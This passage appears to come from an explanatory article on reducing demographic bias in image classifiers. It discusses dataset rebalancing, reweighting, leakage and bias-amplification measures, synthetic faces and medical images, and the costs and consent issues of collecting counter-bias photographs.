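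The 20-point gain in Europe is suspicious because ImageNet already has plenty of European pictures. Much of the improvement probably came from the model learning the style of GeoDE pictures, which show one well-lit object filling at least a quarter of the frame. But the region a picture came from also mattered. When the researchers added GeoDE pictures from one region at a time, accuracy in that region rose more than accuracy in Europe, and was still rising when they ran out of pictures.

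In another test, the network's overall accuracy rose from 60% to 69% on 13 kinds of object from Dollar Street, which has a different style of photograph. Accuracy rose from 36% to 63% on light fixtures and from 19% to 36% on cleaning equipment, but fell from 76% to 68% on dustbins and from 89% to 85% on stoves.

The instructions given to photographers may explain the result for stoves. At first, too few people sent in pictures of stoves, so the researchers defined a stove as any electric, gas or induction cooking surface. Under that definition, people who cook over wood or charcoal would have had nothing to photograph, but Dollar Street includes homes like theirs. Comparing accuracy for each type of stove would test this explanation.

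In *The Dollar Street Dataset* (2022), Gaviria Rojas, Diamos and colleagues used Dollar Street itself for training. They matched 96 of its topics to ImageNet labels, which left 21,536 pictures. Seven networks trained on ImageNet averaged 57.4% top-5 accuracy for the richest income quartile and 18.0% for the poorest. They then trained one of the networks, a ResNet, further on 60% of the pictures. Its average accuracy on homes it had not seen was 75.0%, and MLCommons, which publishes the dataset, reports at least 70% at every income level.

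This is the largest improvement for poor households in any of these experiments, but part of it may come from learning Dollar Street's practice of labelling objects by their use. If a family cleans their teeth with their hands, a picture of a hand may have the label "toothbrush". A network that learns to answer "toothbrush" gets a higher score, but "hand" would be more useful to a blind user. To find out how much the network learned about poor homes in particular, researchers could train it further on only the richer homes and compare its accuracy on the poorer ones.

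### Photographs balanced by skin tone but not by time of day

Developers can also rebalance the pictures they already have. One method gives rare combinations more weight in training. *Bias In, Bias Out?* describes a version that divides by how common each combination is. If a share $\rho$ of the training pictures follows a stereotype, the weights are:

$$w_{\text{follows}} = \frac{k}{\rho}, \qquad w_{\text{breaks}} = \frac{k}{1-\rho}$$

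Here $k$ is a constant that can differ between the two formulas but is the same in this example. If 95% of the photographs of blond people show women, each photograph of a blond man gets 19 times as much weight as each photograph of a blond woman. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) applies this idea to celebrity portraits, in which blond hair and gender are linked. A simpler method is to discard pictures from the larger group.

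Both methods balance only the features the developer has thought of. For example, a gun detector might be trained on 1,000 photographs of guns and 1,000 of tools. In each set, half the photographs show people with darker skin and half show people with lighter skin, so skin tone gives no clue to the object. But the time of day does give a clue, to the same extent for both groups.

| | Night | Day |
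|---|---:|---:|
| Guns | 900 | 100 |
| Tools | 100 | 900 |

A model that labels every dark picture "gun" would be right 90% of the time. If the developer tested it on more photographs from the same source, it would wrongly flag 10% of the tools in each group, and an audit would show no gap between the groups.

Now suppose that more people in group A work night shifts, so once the product is in use, 60% of their tool photographs are night scenes, compared with 20% for group B. The model will wrongly flag 60% of group A's tools and 20% of group B's. A real detector would probably also use the shape of the object, which would narrow the gap. A developer who knew about the problem could have removed the link between darkness and guns by giving night-time tools and daytime guns nine times the weight.

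### Leakage and bias amplification

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, found that a network's answers can still reveal a person's gender after researchers balance the labels. They used photographs of people from COCO, which lists the objects in each picture, and imSitu, which names the main action.

They first measured how much the correct labels reveal about gender. A second program, called the attacker, receives only the labels of a picture, such as "handbag" and "umbrella", and guesses whether it shows a man or a woman. Dataset leakage is the share of correct guesses. With $Y_i$ as the labels of picture $i$, $g_i$ as the person's gender and $f$ as the attacker:

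$$\lambda_D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[f(Y_i)=g_i\right]$$

The term in the sum is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. Model leakage, $\lambda_M$, is the same measure for another attacker, which guesses from the classifier's output instead of the correct labels. Wang and colleagues tested the attackers on equal numbers of men and women, so random guessing would give 50%.

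A classifier makes mistakes, and random mistakes hide some of the information about gender. For a fair comparison, the researchers changed the correct labels at random until they were as inaccurate as the classifier's, and measured their leakage again. If both have accuracy $a$, the bias amplification is:

$$\Delta = \lambda_M(a) - \lambda_D(a)$$

A positive value means that the classifier's output reveals more about gender than equally inaccurate labels with purely random errors would.

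Wang and colleagues then discarded pictures until each label appeared about equally often with men and women. The last column gives mean average precision, a standard measure of how well the classifier finds the right labels.

| Training set | Pictures | Dataset leakage | Model leakage | Amplification (points) | Average precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| COCO, original | 22,826 | 67.7% | 70.5% | 9.9 | 58.2% |
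| COCO, balanced | 6,156 | 53.2% | 63.2% | 10.4 | 48.2% |
| imSitu, original | 24,301 | 68.3% | 76.9% | 20.5 | 41.0% |
| imSitu, balanced | 14,684 | 54.0% | 74.8% | 21.6 | 34.6% |

After balancing, the correct labels were poor predictors of gender, but bias amplification stayed almost the same. Wang and colleagues suspect that unlabelled features were the cause. For example, a collection might show equal numbers of men and women cooking, with children in many of the cooking pictures. If children appear more often with women across the whole collection, a classifier that treats children as a sign of cooking will apply the label "cooking" to women too often.

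Balancing still reduced model leakage, by seven points on COCO but only two on imSitu. The amplification figures may be too high, because the attacker on the classifier received the classifier's raw numbers, while the attacker on the correct labels received only yes or no for each label. Raw numbers can reveal more about gender even if the final labels are the same.

Balancing also left COCO with just over a quarter of its pictures, which probably explains much of the lost precision. Training on a random sample of the same size would show how much of the loss comes from having fewer pictures.

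The researchers had more success when they changed the training method. They added a program that predicts gender from the classifier's internal vectors, and trained the classifier to make those predictions fail. On the original COCO pictures, this reduced amplification from 9.9 to 4.6 points, while average precision fell only from 58.2% to 56.4%.

### Balancing a billion captioned pictures

Girrbach and colleagues found that the share of women among pictures captioned with a word predicts much of the gender bias that a CLIP model attaches to the word, so changing those shares ought to reduce the bias. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *CLIP the Bias* by training over 150 models, each on a billion image-text pairs.

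They distinguished two kinds of imbalance in the data. Representation bias measures how far a group's share of the pictures, $\bar{s}_k$, is from the desired share, $\pi_k$. Association bias measures how much more often a label $r$ appears with a group $k$ than without it. Each is the largest such difference in the data:

$$\text{RB} = \max_k \left|\pi_k-\bar{s}_k\right|, \qquad \text{AB} = \max_{k,r}\left|P(r\mid k)-P(r\mid \text{not }k)\right|$$

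If 80% of the pictures show men and the target is 50%, the representation bias is 0.3. If 12% of the pictures of men and 2% of the pictures of women show a pilot, the label "pilot" contributes a difference of 0.1 to the association bias.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues wrote an algorithm that reduces both representation bias and biased associations, such as those between gender and occupation, by choosing which image-text pairs to discard. It removed about 10% of the data. To measure representation bias, they gave a model ordinary ImageNet pictures and compared its average scores for "man" and "woman". Balanced data made these scores more equal, even if the model saw it only in the last 10% of its training. Associations between gender and occupation changed more slowly and depended on how much of the whole training used balanced data, so developers can't rely on a short correction at the end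 to remove them.

The researchers also tried to correct for cues that weren't on their list. A model might connect pilots with men because cockpits look like machines and other pictures show men with machines. The researchers asked a language model for related words, such as "computer" and "briefcase", and balanced those too. This made the scores for "man" and "woman" more equal but worsened the associations with occupations, probably because the algorithm couldn't meet all the conditions at once. Similarly, adding "night" to the list for the gun detector would fix one problem, but adding fifty more words could weaken the correction for "night".

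Balancing the training data made the original CLIP design better at classifying images but worse at matching them with captions. Balancing had removed pictures of people, which are rare in most classification tests but make up over 40% of COCO, one of the caption tests. A newer design, SigLIP, did slightly better on both tasks when the balanced data was also filtered to remove captions that didn't fit their pictures, with its ImageNet accuracy rising from 77.0% to 77.5%.

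In the bias test, SigLIP received one picture of a man and one of a woman and had to choose which person had a given job. The table gives the difference between how often it chose the man and how often it chose the woman, for the job with the largest difference.

| Test pictures | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---:|---:|
| FairFace | 38.8 points | 29.9 points |
| UTKFace | 38.2 points | 33.7 points |
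| MIAP | 28.4 points | 20.5 points |

On FairFace, a difference of 38.8 points means the model chose one gender about 69% of the time, which balancing reduced to about 65%. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing helps but is "insufficient" for fair behaviour, and recommend combining it with other methods.

### Equal groups with unequal accuracy

Many projects aim for the same number of pictures from each group. Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, questioned this aim. They trained programs to decide whether two photographs show the same person, using 89 different mixes of four racial groups. Every training set had 5,000 people with 18 pictures each. With $a_g$ as the accuracy for group $g$ and $\bar a$ as the average, they measured bias by the variance:

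$$V = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{g=1}^{4}(a_g-\bar a)^2$$

The table shows four of the mixes, with the dataset's own names for the groups.

| Training mix | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Average | Variance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 25% each | 71.7% | 71.7% | 80.7% | 75.3% | 74.8% | 13.5 |
| 30% African | 73.0% | 71.8% | 79.3% | 75.2% | 74.8% | 8.2 |
| 30% Caucasian | 71.9% | 71.6% | 80.0% | 75.0% | 74.6% | 11.4 |
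| 40% Caucasian | 71.6% | 71.3% | 81.4% | 74.8% | 74.8% | 16.5 |

Moving from equal groups to 30% African faces reduced the variance in accuracy between groups by more than a third and left average accuracy unchanged. The size of that improvement is uncertain, because going from 25% to 30% Caucasian faces also appeared to reduce the variance, even though Caucasian faces already had the highest accuracy. The equal mix may have done poorly by chance, and repeated training runs would show how much these figures vary. The results support the weaker claim that equal numbers don't guarantee equal accuracy.

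The way each group is photographed may be part of the reason. A program trained only on Asian faces judged 71.8% of the Asian test pairs correctly, while one trained only on African faces judged 75.0% of them correctly. Many of the Asian training pictures were close-ups, unlike the test pictures. Gwilliam and colleagues suggest that this difference in face size could affect the results, much as the time of day does in the gun example.

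Low variance between groups also doesn't mean a program works well. The training mix with the lowest variance had 25% African and 75% Asian faces, and none from the other two groups. Training only on Asian faces gave low accuracy for every group, so this mix may have made the groups more equal mainly by making the program worse. The four groups are also crude, because the dataset puts everyone into one of them regardless of how they describe their own race.

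### Generated birds, faces and X-rays

If pictures of a rare combination are hard to find, a developer can generate them, but the generator may have the same bias. Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, used a test in which most water birds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land. When they prompted the image generator Stable Diffusion for a water bird on land, it often produced images with water in the background.

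They therefore trained the generator further on real pictures from each combination. They made 5,000 images per combination, kept the best 75% according to CLIP, and trained a classifier on these. Finally, they retrained only its last layer on the real pictures, so that the biased real data would be less likely to bring back the old bias.

Training on generated pictures worked about as well as standard methods on the original data and much better when 99.9% of the training pictures followed the stereotype. At that level, a reweighting method has almost no exceptions to give more weight to. A generator also has few exceptions to learn from, so the researchers made pictures of blond men, for example, with a generator trained on blond women. The resulting classifier may learn to recognize blond men as that generator draws them.

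Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues (2026) found in *SynthFaces* that asking a generator for equal numbers of each group can also produce faces with little variety. They compared three ways of generating 1,000 faces. The imbalance measure is 0 when every category of age, race and gender is equally common. With only two categories, 0.1 would correspond to a split of about 72% to 28%. The variety measure is higher when each face differs more from the one most similar to it.

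| Method | Imbalance | Variety |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flux.2, same request each time | 0.891 | 0.257 |
| Flux.2, requests that rotate through the groups | 0.101 | 0.201 |
| The researchers' own method | 0.037 | 0.751 |

Rotating through the groups made the number of faces in each group much more even, but it also made the faces more alike. A classifier trained on them might recognise the generator's standard elderly Indian woman but fail on many real ones. The researchers' method, which first generates a list of numbers describing a face and then draws the face from it, produced far more variety. Even so, when a combination of traits was rare among the real faces the method relied on, the generated faces often resembled one another, and the researchers had to remove some.

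Several vision-language models also filtered out faces with visible defects. This improved image quality but made the ages less balanced, because the defects were more common in some groups than in others. The finished collection has about 150,000 pictures of 15,000 invented people.

Some of the clearest measurements from 2026 come from medical images, where the correct label is less open to dispute. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) tested a disease classifier on ten groups defined by sex and age. It scored the classifier using a correlation that is 1 for perfect answers and about 0 for guessing.

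| Training data | Average score | Worst group |
|---|---:|---:|
| All 58,499 real images | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| A balanced selection of the real images | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| All real images plus 40,000 balanced synthetic ones | 0.85 | 0.33 |

Adding the synthetic images nearly doubled the worst group's score and raised the average. Discarding real images raised the worst group's score only slightly and lowered the average. But the worst group still scored far below the others. With only 500 real images, adding the same 40,000 synthetic ones made the classifier worse, because it learned mostly from images that differ from real scans.

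*To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) describes a similar experiment with chest X-rays. The researchers chose training X-rays in which a lung condition was linked to the patient's sex, then added one generated X-ray for each real one, with the link reversed. If 90% of the real X-rays of one sex showed the condition, only 10% of the generated ones would, which gives 50% overall. The classifier improved, but the researchers had created the imbalance themselves and knew exactly what to correct.

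Generated pictures can also contain traces that a classifier learns to rely on. If a developer adds generated pictures only for dark-skinned people holding tools, the classifier may learn to associate those traces with tools, and then miss the tool in a real photograph of a dark-skinned electrician, which has no such traces. *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* (2026) warns of this problem in programs that detect faked videos, and notes that fairness gained from synthetic data may not carry over to real footage. Generating pictures for every combination, as Basu and colleagues did, makes the traces less useful to the classifier.

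### Small groups, stereotypes and wrong labels

The number of combinations grows quickly as a developer balances more features. ImageNet's standard training set has about 1,200 pictures per label. Dividing these evenly among FairFace's seven racial categories and two genders would leave about 86 pictures per combination. Also separating day from night and indoors from outdoors would leave about 21. In practice, the pictures would be spread far less evenly.

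If the developer discards pictures to make the combinations equal, the rarest combination determines the size of the training set. If the developer weights the pictures instead, a few may count hundreds of times each, and the network can memorise them. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also raise the broader concern that a network large enough to get every training picture right may end up much the same whatever the weights are. They argue that this matters less for models like CLIP, which train on billions of pictures only a few times each.

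Pictures meant to represent a group can also introduce a new stereotype. If the pictures collected or generated for "Nigerian house" show mud huts, a classifier trained on them may get worse at recognising a block of flats in Lagos. GeoDE reduces this risk because its contributors were asked to photograph things around them. But they needed a phone with the Appen app, and most of those in Africa were in Egypt, Nigeria or South Africa. They were also asked to take pictures in good light, so GeoDE leaves out many of the dimly lit pictures that would help with low-income homes.

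Adding more pictures to a training set can't correct bias that comes from the labels. If a platform's rules count every bare chest as a violation, for example, the platform would have to change the rule and relabel the pictures before retraining could help.

### Consent and cost

GeoDE cost $1.08 per picture, or about $67,000 in total, not counting the researchers' time. Per picture, that is about a tenth of what FHIBE, Sony's collection of consented portraits, cost. GeoDE was cheaper partly because it contains few pictures of people, but this also means a classifier can't learn about brides, masks or hands from it.

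Asking people already in a training set for more pictures may cost less than recruiting new people. In another experiment, Gwilliam and colleagues added 12,500 pictures of one racial group to a face recognition training set. In almost every comparison, adding five pictures of each person already in the set improved accuracy more than adding ten pictures each of new people. This result may not apply to object recognition, where ten more photographs of the same stove would add little.

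The families in Dollar Street signed consent forms and can have their pictures removed, but they weren't paid. Gapminder, which collected the pictures, wanted participation to be voluntary and didn't want photographers to buy access to people's homes, so families got at most a small gift such as a portrait or a toy. That rule is reasonable for an educational website but harder to defend now that the licence allows companies to train commercial products on the pictures. Gaviria Rojas and colleagues acknowledge that families may not have had this use in mind when they agreed. Removing a picture also doesn't remove what existing models have learned from it.

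Generated faces avoid some of these problems but still depend on real people. Karpukhin and colleagues trained their method on data from about 50,000 real faces in three existing collections.

### Targeted pictures for a known gap

Counter-bias training sets can work very well once someone has identified what the existing data lacks. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that, for 13 kinds of object, a classifier trained on 250 Dollar Street pictures recognised objects in other Dollar Street pictures as well as one trained on 3,000 GeoDE pictures did. Both collections are geographically diverse, so diversity in general helped much less than similarity to the pictures the classifier would have to recognise.

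The same applies to the invented gun detector. If the developer noticed that it reacts to darkness and added 800 night-time pictures of tools, the training set would have as many tools as guns at night. But nine out of ten daytime pictures would still show tools, so the detector might miss a gun in daylight. Adding 800 daytime pictures of guns as well would bring all four combinations to 900 pictures each. At GeoDE's price per picture, the 1,600 new pictures would cost about $1,700, though pictures of guns would probably cost more than GeoDE's pictures of objects such as soap.

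The developer should then test the new detector on photographs from a different source and report each group's day and night results separately. If group A's tools still cause more false alarms than group B's at the same time of day, another cue is causing the difference, and the developer must find it before choosing which pictures to add next.
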